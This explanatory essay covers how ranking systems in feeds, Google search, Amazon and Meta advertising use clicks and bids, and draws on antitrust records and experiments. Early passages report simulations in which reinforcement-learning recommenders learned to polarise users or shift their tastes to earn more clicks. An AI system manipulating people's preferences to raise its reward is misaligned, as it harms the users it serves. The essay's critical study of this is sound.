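Krueger and colleagues consider a company that judges its recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. Accuracy can rise because the predictions get better, or because users as a group get easier to predict, which happens if their interests shift or the unpredictable ones leave. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service in which seeing an article raises a reader's interest in its topic, and readers return more often if the top article suits them. They ran 20 copies of the recommender and regularly replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. Accuracy rose faster than under ordinary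 training, but readers' interests moved further and the mix of readers changed faster. The company's stated goal was the same under both training methods.

Reinforcement learning creates a more direct incentive because it trains software, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as possible over many steps, so the software can accept a loss now for a larger gain later. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a system that makes 30 recommendations in a row from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. The simulation assumes that seeing articles from the opposing side makes people keener on articles from their own side.

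In the simulation, a left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one, so each right-wing recommendation loses the system 0.3 expected clicks. Suppose eight of them (an invented figure) raise the user's interest in left-wing articles to 75%, the highest level the simulation allows. The system loses 2.4 clicks on those eight, but then gains 0.35 on each left-wing recommendation, or 5.25 over the next 15. The trained system followed this pattern. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's politics, the second quarter showing mostly articles from the other side, and the rest showing articles the user now liked more. It could not polarise centrist users, so it recommended what they already preferred. The manipulation brought little advantage, since a much cruder method earned similar rewards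 without being designed to polarise anyone, but the system learned to manipulate users every time it was retrained.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a system that planned ahead with one that considered only the next choice. The system that planned ahead earned more engagement from simulated users (7.49 against 5.71), but its choices were worth almost nothing when judged by the tastes those users had started with (−0.08 against 1.99). Adding a penalty for shifting users' tastes lowered engagement to 5.28 and raised the score by original tastes to 6.21.

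Changes of taste are not bad in themselves, since people come to love music they once found dull. Carroll and colleagues therefore needed a standard for acceptable change, and used a mixture of users' original tastes and the tastes those users would have developed with random recommendations. Both baselines are crude, as the researchers acknowledge, and a system that held people to their original tastes would be a poor one.

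All of this evidence comes from simulations, whose designers built in both the ability to change users and a reward for doing so. Kasirzadeh and Evans concede that their simulation reveals little about how the problem would appear in practice. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences real systems have. Carroll and colleagues also report that YouTube and Meta had worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations, so the risk isn't confined to toy systems. But it remains unproven that any deployed system has learned to change people's tastes because doing so increases its reward.

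It would be hard to prove that maximising engagement leaves users worse off, because companies record users' behaviour and not their preferences. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) faced this difficulty in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a study of one of China's largest short-video apps. For a week in 2022, the app made a randomly chosen group of users more likely to see, between 1 and 5 a.m., a short video in which a celebrity told them to go to sleep. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

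Luo and colleagues think the reminders revealed a taste that some users already had. The app had rarely shown these users celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether they would like them. The reminders supplied that data, and the feed then offered more such videos. This is plausible, but the experiment randomised the reminders and not the software's learning, so the explanation rests on patterns in what people saw and watched afterwards. A new liking for celebrities could produce some of the same patterns.

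### Would a company drive away its own users?

The app's maker had a commercial reason to want its users to sleep well, because people who sleep badly may eventually stop using the app. The same reasoning supports a general reply to these worries. A platform earns money from a user over years, so it gains little from an extra hour tonight if the user deletes the app next month. A company that measures retention (how many users keep coming back) should notice when it is driving users away.

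The two-selves model partly supports this reply. Suppose half of Feed Y's users have time worth 1 per item, as before, and the other half have time worth 0.5. When p rises from two-thirds to 0.75, the average visit grows from four items to five, but total viewing falls by more than a third because the users whose time is worth 1 stop coming. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend that companies look at how many people visit as well as how long they stay.

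However, even when the need to keep users restrains the company, it does so only weakly. Users in the model return as long as a visit is no worse than doing something else, so the company can take almost all the benefit for itself without losing them, as it does in the example when p is two-thirds.

The risk of losing users gives them no protection if they return for reasons other than benefit. They may return out of habit, keep misjudging how long they will stay, or have nowhere else to go because their friends, customers or school groups are all on the same app. A harm that falls on a small minority may barely move the average, and if the unhappiest users leave, those who remain will look more satisfied. A loss of users also takes time to show up in the figures.

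Optimising directly for retention would deal with the delay, but it could increase the risk that the system changes users' preferences. A system rewarded for keeping users for years, rather than only for their next click, can score higher by changing what they will want later. Carroll and colleagues' simulation suggests that such a system may raise engagement by moving people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Retention figures would then look excellent because users would be coming back for things they had learned to want.

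## How do clicks and advertising shape search results?

Search engines learn from clicks, as social feeds do, but they can also judge how well a page answers the user's query. Advertising complicates ranking because a search company earns nothing directly when someone clicks a free result. Most public knowledge of how clicks and advertising interact comes from *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case about the company that handled nearly 90% of American searches in 2020.

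### From the web to ten links

In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), Judge Amit Mehta described how a search engine finds and ranks web pages. Software called a crawler copies web pages and follows their links to find more. Google keeps hundreds of billions of pages in an index. When a query arrives, the search engine corrects the spelling, adds synonyms and retrieves tens of thousands of pages that might match. It scores several hundred of these in detail and shows the best ten or so.

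The score draws on more than 100 raw signals, according to the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), an exhibit with notes of a call between Nayak, an expert witness and lawyers. Google first combines raw signals into a few broader ones, in roughly this form:

signal = a₁ log x₁ + a₂ log x₂ + … + aₙ log xₙ

Each x is a raw signal and each a is its weight. Because of the logarithms, doubling a raw signal always adds the same amount, so a page with a million links pointing to it doesn't automatically rank far above one with a thousand.

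The US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) lists three raw signals that are fundamental to judging whether a page matches a query: the links that point to the page, the words on it, and what people did after clicking on it. Google scores quality separately, mainly by how trustworthy the site is, and this score stays much the same whatever the query. Kim started the quality team about 17 years before the call to deal with "content farms", which paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands of articles on each topic.

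### What Google learns from clicks

Navboost, one of Google's most important ranking systems, is essentially a large table of queries and pages. It records how often people clicked on each page after typing a given query, with separate counts by location and type of device. If people in Britain who search for "football" mostly click on Premier League pages and people in Texas click on NFL pages, Navboost can help Google give each group the results it wants.

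The table covers the past 13 months. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Bing, the second-largest search engine, would need more than 17 years to collect as much data as Google does in that time. Google was long reluctant to discuss its use of clicks in public. Its former engineer Eric Lehman testified that "pretty much everyone knows we're using clicks in rankings," according to Search Engine Land's *Former Googler*. Lehman also said that newer language models were making user data less important, but the court found that they had not replaced Navboost.

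Google also considers a click signal, which Kim defined as how long a user historically stayed on a page before going back to the results. Someone who returns after five seconds and tries the next link probably didn't find what they wanted, and if many people do this, the page is probably a poor match for the query. A quick return is weaker evidence when the question is simple, since five seconds is long enough to read a shop's opening hours.

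The position effect distorts clicks in search as it does in feeds. Nayak described an early signal that divided the number of clicks on a link by the number of times Google had shown it. This favoured links already at the top, so an engineer changed the calculation to allow for position. In a hypothetical case where the top link usually gets 30% of clicks and the second gets 12%, a top link with 27% is doing worse than expected and a second link with 18% is doing better than expected, even though the top link has more clicks.

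Nayak also said Google avoids simply predicting clicks, because they are easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for user experience. The company pays people to rate results and uses their ratings to evaluate search quality. Nayak's account served Google's interests, but the trial record supports it, and Google's search does differ from a feed that ranks mainly by predicted engagement.

The engagement critique therefore fits search badly. A good result can end a search in seconds, so an engine that tried to maximise time on its own pages would serve its users badly. The long visits that Google rewards are mostly to other companies' websites, so they don't directly give Google more time to show adverts on its results page. The two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues hardly applies either, since few people keep searching on impulse once they have found what they need, such as a plumber. The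 stronger worry is that Google profits from sending people to advertisers.

### The advertising auction

Google sells the adverts above its free results in an auction that takes a fraction of a second. Text adverts, which resemble ordinary results but carry the label "Sponsored", brought in about 80% of its search advertising revenue in 2020. The US District Court for the District of Columbia gives the formula that ranks them:

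score = bid × predicted click rate − β

The bid is the most an advertiser will pay for one click. The predicted click rate is the probability that this user will click, which Google treats as a proxy for the advert's quality. β is a deduction for "blindness", meant to reflect how showing the advert will affect people's future engagement with adverts, since users who see an irrelevant advert may become more likely to ignore the next one.

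Suppose, with invented numbers, that β is the same for two adverts and can be left out:

| Advert | Bid | Predicted click rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 | 5% | 0.20 |
| B | $2 | 12% | 0.24 |

B ranks above A with half the bid because people are more likely to click on it. In a simple version of the auction, B pays just enough per click to stay ahead of A, which is 0.20 ÷ 0.12, or about $1.67, rather than its full bid.

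This ranking resembles the value model of a social feed, except that the advertiser sets the weight through its bid. Ranking by engagement stops a company from buying the top place with an advert that nobody wants, and advertisers pay only when someone clicks. But a misleading advert can also attract clicks, and the most useful product may come from a seller who can't afford to bid.

Google can raise prices without any change in the bids. One method, called squashing, increases the runner-up's predicted click rate. If Google raises the rate of A, the runner-up, from 5% to 5.5%, A's score becomes 0.22 and B has to pay about $1.83 per click, or 10% more. Google said squashing gave smaller advertisers a chance against runaway winners. For six weeks in 2017, Google tested a different method by charging 15% of advertisers much higher prices for extra links and text in their adverts. Half of the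 initial gain in revenue lasted. The court concluded that Google had charged more than it could have in a competitive market. This harmed advertisers directly, and shoppers may bear some of the cost if sellers raise their prices.

Only about a fifth of Google's queries are commercial, meaning that Google tries to show adverts for them, and its policy allows at most four text adverts on a page. Google says nobody can pay for a better place among the free results, a statement reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google*. But adverts push those results down the page, so they affect what people click even if they never change the results' order. When asked at the trial whether users would be better off with free results alone, a Google witness said that people who are thinking of buying something want some well-matched adverts, and cited the company's own user studies, according to a transcript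 published by The Capitol Forum (2023).

### The 2019 emails

On 5 February 2019, Jerry Dischler, an advertising executive at Google, declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, over search revenue in an email that the US Department of Justice later submitted as evidence. For seven weeks, engineers from the search team and from Chrome, Google's browser, investigated why queries were growing more slowly than expected.

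Ben Gomes, then the head of search, wrote that the search team was "getting too close to the money" and worried that "growth is all we are thinking about", as The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023) reports. The pressure continued in May, when Dischler said in an email, another exhibit from the US Department of Justice (2023), that the advertising side was "neutral to mechanism" as long as it could reverse the loss of revenue from missing queries. According to Search Engine Journal, Dischler also wrote that the best chance of meeting the quarter's target was an "injection" of queries from Chrome, and that the search team was speeding up the launch of a mobile layout that would bring in more revenue.

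The number of queries rises when more people find a search engine useful, but also when people have to search again because the first results were bad. A company could probably increase the number by switching off spelling correction. Gomes's concern is good evidence that commercial targets were reaching the people responsible for search quality, but the emails do not show that Google made its results worse to get more queries.

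Google has said that its advertising systems do not affect the free results, and it called a claim that it weakened its spam protections in March 2019 "baseless speculation". The critic Ed Zitron replies in *In Response To Google*, published in Where's Your Ed At, that advertising executives could influence search without any link between the two software systems, by putting pressure on the people who ran it. Google's denial does leave this possibility open, but pressure on managers is not proof that rankings got worse.

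### The antitrust case

In 2020 Google tested how much revenue it would lose if its results got worse. For about three months it degraded parts of its ranking enough to lower its quality score by one point, about twice the drop that removing Wikipedia from the index would cause. The US District Court for the District of Columbia records that global search revenue fell by only 0.66% to 0.99%. Google's Pandu Nayak warned that a larger decline in quality might drive away disproportionately more people, and three months may be too short for users to change their habits. Even so, the test suggests that the fear of losing users restrained Google only weakly.

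Mehta's ruling of 5 August 2024 helps explain why. Google paid browser makers, phone makers and mobile networks more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine. Mehta held that these exclusive agreements illegally maintained Google's monopolies in general search and in search text adverts. He described Google as the industry's highest-quality search engine, and said its rivals could not get enough users, and so enough click data, to compete properly.

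The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), dated 2 September, set out the remedies. Mehta banned exclusive agreements and ordered Google to share some of its index and user data with qualified competitors, but did not make it sell Chrome or stop paying to be the default. The index data includes each page's address, a spam score and when Google last crawled it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*. Google objects that rivals would benefit from decades of its work and that spammers could use the data to learn how its systems operate.

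Both sides have appealed. Google argues that it won its users fairly. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it told the appeals court (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The states want a ban on payments for default placement (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the court to hear the case as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They are still arguing in Mehta's court about how to carry out the remedies.

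### Have search results become worse?

Many people complain that Google now returns pages written for search engines rather than for readers. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tested this for product-review searches in *Is Google Getting Worse?* They tracked the results of 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones", on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. They collected Google's results through Startpage, which passes them on.

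Pages that ranked higher were on average more heavily optimised for search engines and showed signs of simpler, more repetitive writing. They also contained more affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader buys something. Most of the product reviews in the search results used such links, though only a small share of product reviews on the web do. Google's updates reduced spam, but usually only for a while.

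This looks like Goodhart's law, with writers adding whatever features the search engine rewards. But the study lasted one year, so it cannot show that search is worse than it was a decade ago. Google's results improved somewhat during that year, as the company pointed out in reply. It also said that product reviews are a small part of search. The researchers inferred quality from features of the text and did not ask readers whether the reviews had helped them.

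### Can rankings change people's opinions?

*The search engine manipulation effect* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters. In the American experiments, participants read short biographies of two candidates in an Australian election and then researched them on a mock search engine. Everyone could reach the same 30 pages, but the order varied. One group saw pages favouring one candidate first, another saw pages favouring the opponent first, and a control group saw a mixture.

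Biased rankings increased the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate by 20% or more, for example from 50 people out of 100 to at least 60. Many participants did not notice the bias, and more missed it when the researchers placed one page that favoured the other candidate near the top. The effect was smaller in the last experiment, which used real voters during India's 2014 election, possibly because they already knew more about the candidates.

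Critics accept that order can matter but doubt that these figures apply to real elections. The Americans knew almost nothing about the Australian candidates, had no other source of information, and answered straight after searching. Real voters also hear from friends, television and opposing campaigns over several months. The experiments show what a deliberately biased ranking could do. Google's then head of search, Amit Singhal, replied that the company had never re-ranked results to manipulate users' opinions. Epstein later estimated that Google had shifted millions of votes in 2016, but he did so by applying the experimental effect to search records from fewer than 100 people, which is very weak evidence.

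Robertson, one of the two experimenters, later led Green and other colleagues in a study of real searches, *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (Nature, 2023). They recruited several hundred Americans during each of the 2018 and 2020 election seasons and had them install a browser extension that recorded the results Google showed them, the links they followed and the other websites they visited. They then scored the news sites by how partisan and how reliable they were.

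The news people chose was more partisan, and more often unreliable, than the news Google showed them. This was true of both the links they followed from Google and their browsing as a whole. Google showed people with different politics fairly similar sources, so the study is good evidence against the idea that Google's ranking traps users in partisan "filter bubbles". It does not rule out a smaller influence, because people can only click on results they see, and the researchers did not vary the rankings. The researchers also rated whole websites, so they could miss a slanted article on a moderate site.

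### Self-preferencing

Google runs its own services for comparing products, flights and hotels, and it decides where they appear in its search results. In 2017 the European Commission fined it €2.42 billion for giving its shopping service a prominent box at the top of the page while its algorithms demoted rival comparison sites. On average, the highest-ranked rival appeared on the fourth page. The Commission found that on desktop computers the top free result got about 35% of clicks and the first result on the second page got about 1%, so most users would never have seen the rivals. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in September 2024.

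A newer law, the Digital Markets Act, forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026), adopted on 23 July, found that Google had broken this rule with its services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games. Google argued that changes it had made by March 2024 were enough to comply. The Commission ordered Google to stop and to explain how it would comply, or face further payments. *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the fines announced that day came to €890 million, but this sum also covers restrictions on developers in Google's app store.

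American courts have been less receptive. A group of states sued in 2020, partly over Google's treatment of specialised search services, and Mehta rejected that part of the case before trial. In Google's reply to the lawsuit, *Redesigning Search would harm American consumers and businesses*, Cohen (2020) argued that maps, flight options and opening hours on the results page are useful, and that anyone who dislikes them can go straight to Amazon or Expedia.

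A map beside a restaurant's name saves a click, as Google argues, but another company's map could do the same. Google also uses behaviour to compare its boxes with ordinary results. According to the US Department of Justice (2023), which cites Google's own expert witness, a system called Glue combines clicks, hovers, scrolls and swipes into a common measure that helps determine which features appear and where. A box may attract clicks because it is useful, or because it is large and near the top. Neither European case had to determine how much worse off users were, so the evidence that Google favoured itself is stronger than the evidence that this harmed people who search.

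### AI answers above the links

Google now puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the links for more than 20% of searches. Pew Research Center (2025) studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. The summaries may not explain the whole difference, because Google tends to show them for questions, and people may be less likely to click on results for those anyway.

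In a paper described in *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026), Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen found that Google's AI Overviews cut clicks by about 40% without measurably improving how users rated the search or how easily they found information. Google has suggested that the visits websites lose are mostly low-value. If so, the remaining visits should be longer, but an experiment covered in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) found no measurable difference in time on site or in returns to the search page.

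Estimates for individual websites vary widely. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington paper's estimate that Wikipedia lost about 5% of its visits from search, though Google disputes the measure. According to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89%. That figure is a maximum from a company with a grievance, so it is weak evidence about the typical publisher.

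AI Overviews also accelerated an existing rise in searches that end without a click. The share of such searches was 49% in 2019, 60% in 2024 and 68% in the first four months of 2026, according to The Blog Herald's *Zero-click Google searches passed two-thirds in early 2026* (2026). Earlier features, such as boxes that quote an answer from a website, had already reduced the need to click. The figures do not distinguish users who got their answer at once from those who gave up or searched again.

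Google says the total number of clicks it sends to websites has been "relatively stable" from year to year, but *Google says AI not causing traffic declines* (9to5Google) notes that the company gave no specific figures. In December 2026, Google began showing site owners how many clicks its AI features send them. It says half of the sites that appear in those features every day get a higher click rate there than in search overall. *Google has revealed its AI click data* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) checked a set of sites and found that most did not, but acknowledges that they are not a fair sample. The new figures also cannot show how many visits a site would have had without the AI summaries.

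Clicks on adverts seem to fall too. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, studied informational queries from 42 organisations and found that, where an AI Overview appeared, the click rate on adverts fell from about 20% to 6% between June 2024 and September 2025. Its clients are not typical of all advertisers, and the study did not randomly assign who saw a summary. Google said in 2025 that searches with AI Overviews earned about as much as searches without them, and its search revenue continued to grow. Click rates on these queries could fall without reducing revenue because most informational queries never carried many adverts, and Google can also place adverts in and around the summaries.

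A correct summary saves the user time, so a shorter visit is a benefit. The websites it draws on bear the immediate loss, which competition authorities in the EU, Britain, Brazil and India are examining. Users could be worse off later if those sites publish less, and an experiment that hides the summaries from some people would not detect this.

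## How do ranking systems influence what people buy?

Online shops can rank products by how likely people are to buy them, but they also earn more from some sales than others and charge sellers for prominent places. Experiments show that the order of products affects purchases, mainly by changing which ones people look at. Social networks use similar predictions to choose who sees an advert for a product, which can help fraudsters find victims.

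### How a shop orders its products

In its reply to a 2026 lawsuit, Amazon said its early search results favoured products with many reviews, good ratings, and high click and purchase rates. Established products did better on all of these measures, so shoppers didn't see newer ones even when they were more useful. Amazon gives this as one reason for selling adverts in its search results. For instance, people looking for phone cables kept seeing old best-sellers until the makers of portable chargers paid for adverts.

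Sellers bid for adverts by stating the most they will pay for a click. Hundreds of thousands of adverts may compete for a single search. Amazon's software discards the less relevant ones until fewer than a thousand remain, then ranks those by bid and by relevance, which includes the chance that the shopper will respond. Google's advertising auction combines bids and predictions in a similar way. Each winning advert pushes the ordinary ("organic") results below it further down the page.

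This invented example shows how paid placement and profit margins can pull against the shopper's interest. A shop has three kettles and one top place:

| Kettle | Chance of purchase | Shop's income per sale | Advert income per view | Expected income per view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match | 6% | $4.50 | none | $0.27 |
| Sponsored | 3% | $6.00 | $0.15 | $0.33 |
| Shop's own brand | 4% | $9.00 | none | $0.36 |

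The sponsored kettle's seller pays $1 per click and 15% of viewers click, so each view earns the shop $0.15 on average. Ranking by chance of purchase puts the best match first and the sponsored kettle last, while ranking by expected income puts the shop's own brand first and the best match last. A real shop has reasons not to rank purely by expected income, since shoppers who keep failing to find the best match may go elsewhere. Amazon does not list profit margin as a factor in its organic or advert ranking.

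### The antitrust case against Amazon

In September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Amazon. Their *Complaint* (2023) alleges that Amazon filled its search results with adverts although its executives knew this made the results worse. On phones, adverts are often the only results visible without scrolling, and 70% of shoppers never go past the first page. One executive collected examples of bad adverts, including one for buck urine that appeared in the first sponsored place in a search for "water bottles". The FTC says Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, told managers to "accept more defects", meaning irrelevant adverts. According to Fortune (2023), the complaint also quotes senior executives as agreeing that "we'd be crazy not to" show more adverts.

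The most useful evidence comes from Amazon's own research, as the FTC describes it. An internal study found that showing more adverts lowered purchase rates and made people more likely to abandon a search. Engineers reportedly found that the number of customers who bought something fell by a small but detectable amount in the short term, though advertising revenue far outweighed this fall. The small fall suggests that some people did not find what they wanted, but that most still did. In 2018 Amazon's economists found that sponsored products had a higher median price than the organic results beside them. The size of the gap is redacted in the public complaint, and the more expensive products may also have been better.

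The FTC also accuses Amazon of favouring its own products. Amazon used to show a box of expert recommendations from other websites. After it bought Ring, which makes video doorbells, Ring's staff complained that the box recommended rival doorbells. The head of search objected to rigging the recommendations, but Amazon allegedly went on to block certain competing products from the box. In categories where Amazon sold its own product, it showed the box only if the recommendation included that product.

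Amazon also ranks sellers of the same product against each other. It picks one offer for the "Buy Box", the panel with the "Add to Cart" button, and nearly 98% of Amazon's sales go through this box. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports the FTC's claim that since 2015 Amazon has removed sellers from the box when it finds their product cheaper on another site. Amazon says its pricing rules protect customers' trust, and a shop has a fair reason not to feature a poor deal. But a seller can get back into the box either by lowering its price on Amazon or by raising it elsewhere. The FTC and the states estimate that the rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year, not including the harm from adverts.

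Amazon asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the FTC had not shown any anticompetitive behaviour or effects, according to PYMNTS. In September 2024 Judge John Chun let the federal claims and most of the state claims proceed, according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. He did not decide whether the claims were true. The FTC's main allegations of illegal conduct concern Amazon's treatment of discounts and its pressure on sellers to use its warehouses. The FTC uses the adverts mainly as evidence of monopoly power, arguing that a company with strong rivals could not worsen its search results and keep growing. The FTC could therefore win without a detailed ruling on how much the adverts harm shoppers.

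In October 2026 Amazon asked Chun to dismiss part of the case, according to Action Network's campaign page *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*. The two sides answered each other's pre-trial requests on 25 November, and their final replies are due on 23 December. Chun is due to start the non-jury trial on 29 March 2027, a date first reported in MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). The trial may be delayed, because a California judge has called the January start of a separate trial unrealistic, and Amazon and the FTC disagree about whether the later trials must move too (Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*).

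### The dispute over advert prices

On 31 August 2026, the FTC and 22 states filed a second lawsuit against Amazon, accusing it of misleading 1.2 million advertisers about its auctions (Anderson, 2026, *Federal Trade Commission and 22 states sue Amazon over inflated advertising prices*). Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions* puts the alleged overcharge at more than $20 billion.

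Advertisers in a standard second-price auction pay just enough to beat the runner-up. Amazon added a "soft reserve", its own estimate of what an ad slot is worth. If a seller bids $2.00 and needs $1.00 to beat the runner-up, a soft reserve of $1.60 raises the price to $1.60. A seller who bids $1.40, below the reserve, can still win but pays the full $1.40. The FTC says Amazon hid such charges. Amazon says it told advertisers that they might pay as much as their bid, that reserves are common in the industry, and that the FTC relies on a few outdated training materials.

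Amazon also says that average winning bids halved between 2019 and 2024, while the price of a click stayed flat after inflation. If both figures cover the same adverts, winners paid about twice as large a share of their bids in 2024 as in 2019. That fits Amazon's explanation that better relevance let lower bids win, but reserve prices could also have kept the price of a click from falling.

It is unclear how much of this cost shoppers bear. According to Picchi, in *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon over alleged secret ad surcharge scheme*, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said advertisers largely passed the costs on to consumers. Amazon replies that the FTC itself assumed advertisers did not pass them on when it calculated damages. However, the 2023 complaint quotes an Amazon executive who thought customers would probably bear the extra cost of adverts.

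Amazon's best evidence on quality is that about 92% of the adverts it selected in 2024 did not have the highest bid. It estimates that shoppers are 58% more likely to see adverts they would consider clicking on than if it ranked by bid alone. Neither figure compares adverts with the organic results they displace, which is the comparison at issue in the antitrust case.

### How often Amazon's own and sponsored products come first

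In 2021 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, examined about 3,500 popular product searches on Amazon. Amazon's own brands and products sold only on Amazon made up about 6% of the sample but appeared first in about a fifth of the searches. Knowing only whether a product belonged to this group, one could correctly predict seven times out of ten whether it came first. Amazon said it did not favour its own brands in search and treated many of these listings as promotional placements.

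In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) used a browser extension to record what volunteers saw when they shopped. Amazon's brands ranked higher than similar products from other companies, with a boost 30% to 60% as large as the one sponsored products got. The researchers could compare products only on characteristics they observed, such as price and ratings. Amazon may know of others, such as how often people return a product, that would justify part of the difference.

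Adverts are common as well as prominent. SOC (2021), a coalition of labour unions that was campaigning against Amazon, found that third-party adverts made up 28% of the Amazon search results it examined. That count is now five years old.

### Does the order change what people buy?

High-ranked products sell more partly because shops put good products first, so sales figures alone cannot isolate the effect of ranking. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) solved this problem by using data from an experiment in which the travel site Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order. People were more likely to open a hotel's page when it was placed higher. On average, moving a hotel down one place deterred people from opening its page as much as a $1.92 increase in search cost would.

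A hotel's rank made no difference to whether people booked it once they had opened its page. So, as in the Reddit experiment, rank changed what people considered but did not seem to change how they judged it. A shop can still use rank to steer purchases, because people cannot buy a product they never look at. Ursu's model suggests that ranking hotels by their value to travellers would benefit both them and Expedia.

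Shops also influence buyers by showing what is popular. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), often called the Music Lab experiment. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, to a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands for free. Some visitors saw only the titles and bands. The researchers divided the others into eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world began at zero.

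Popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs less popular than when people chose without seeing the counts. The winners also differed between worlds, which suggests that quality alone did not decide success. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came first in one world and 40th in another. Both effects were stronger when the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could finish almost anywhere.

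In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) reversed songs' download counts so that the least popular songs looked like hits. Most songs then moved towards their false popularity, although the very best recovered over time. People also downloaded fewer songs overall. A shop that promotes poor products may therefore lose sales, which gives it some reason to rank better products higher. However, the downloads were free, and people may follow the crowd less when they are paying for a fridge.

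### What shoppers and small sellers gain

Amazon has hundreds of millions of products, so most shoppers could not find what they need without ranking. Recommendations can also help people discover products they would not have searched for. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2019) analysed an experiment with more than a million customers of a large North American retailer. With recommendations such as "people who bought this also bought", individual shoppers could find a wider range of products, and sales of niche products rose. But sales of popular products rose more, so niche products ended up with a smaller share of the total.

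Adverts can help a small firm sell a new product that has no reviews, because the firm can buy the visibility that established rivals already have. That advantage shrinks once everyone has to advertise. Robert Gomez, who sells coffee grinders on Amazon, told The Markup (2023) that sponsored results increasingly filled the top of the page, which made expensive adverts crucial. Small sellers can gain customers through adverts but spend much of their profit on them.

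### How adverts find the people most likely to respond

On a social network, the advertiser describes a broad audience and chooses a goal, such as clicks or purchases. The network's software then picks the people within that audience who are most likely to do what the advertiser wants. Meta ranks adverts roughly like this:

score = bid × predicted chance of the desired action + quality

Because the prediction differs from person to person, the same advert can win the auction for one user and lose it for another, which can strongly skew its audience. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues ran job adverts on Facebook with identical targeting. Facebook delivered the adverts for lumber jobs to an audience of about 90% men and the adverts for supermarket cashier jobs to an audience of about 85% women.

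Advertising software that learns who responds to an advert can help a hearing-aid company find people with hearing loss, but it can also help a criminal find people open to fraud. Suppose 1% of users would fall for a fake investment. An advert shown to 10,000 users at random would reach about 100 of them. If the software finds an audience in which 10% would fall for it, the same number of views would reach about 1,000. The software can do this using only records of what people clicked on or signed up for, without any concept of gullibility. A fraudster may also be able to outbid honest firms for adverts, because taking someone's savings brings in more money than an ordinary sale.

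### Scam adverts on Meta

In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about the scale of this problem, in a series reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, including illegal gambling and prohibited medical products. A narrower category, scam adverts with clear signs of fraud, brought in about $7 billion a year, and Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion of them a day.

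Meta's staff also noted that people who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them, because the system treats the click as a sign of interest. Personalisation can therefore direct fraud towards people who have already responded to it. This observation does not show how much more money they lose as a result, since many people who click will not pay anything.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged other suspected scammers more to win an advertising auction. Meta intended these "penalty bids" to price scammers out, but it earned more from each scam advert that still won. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests after the change showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue, which suggests that the penalties helped users to some extent. A high threshold for bans protects honest businesses from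 being banned by mistake, though it leaves many probable scams running.

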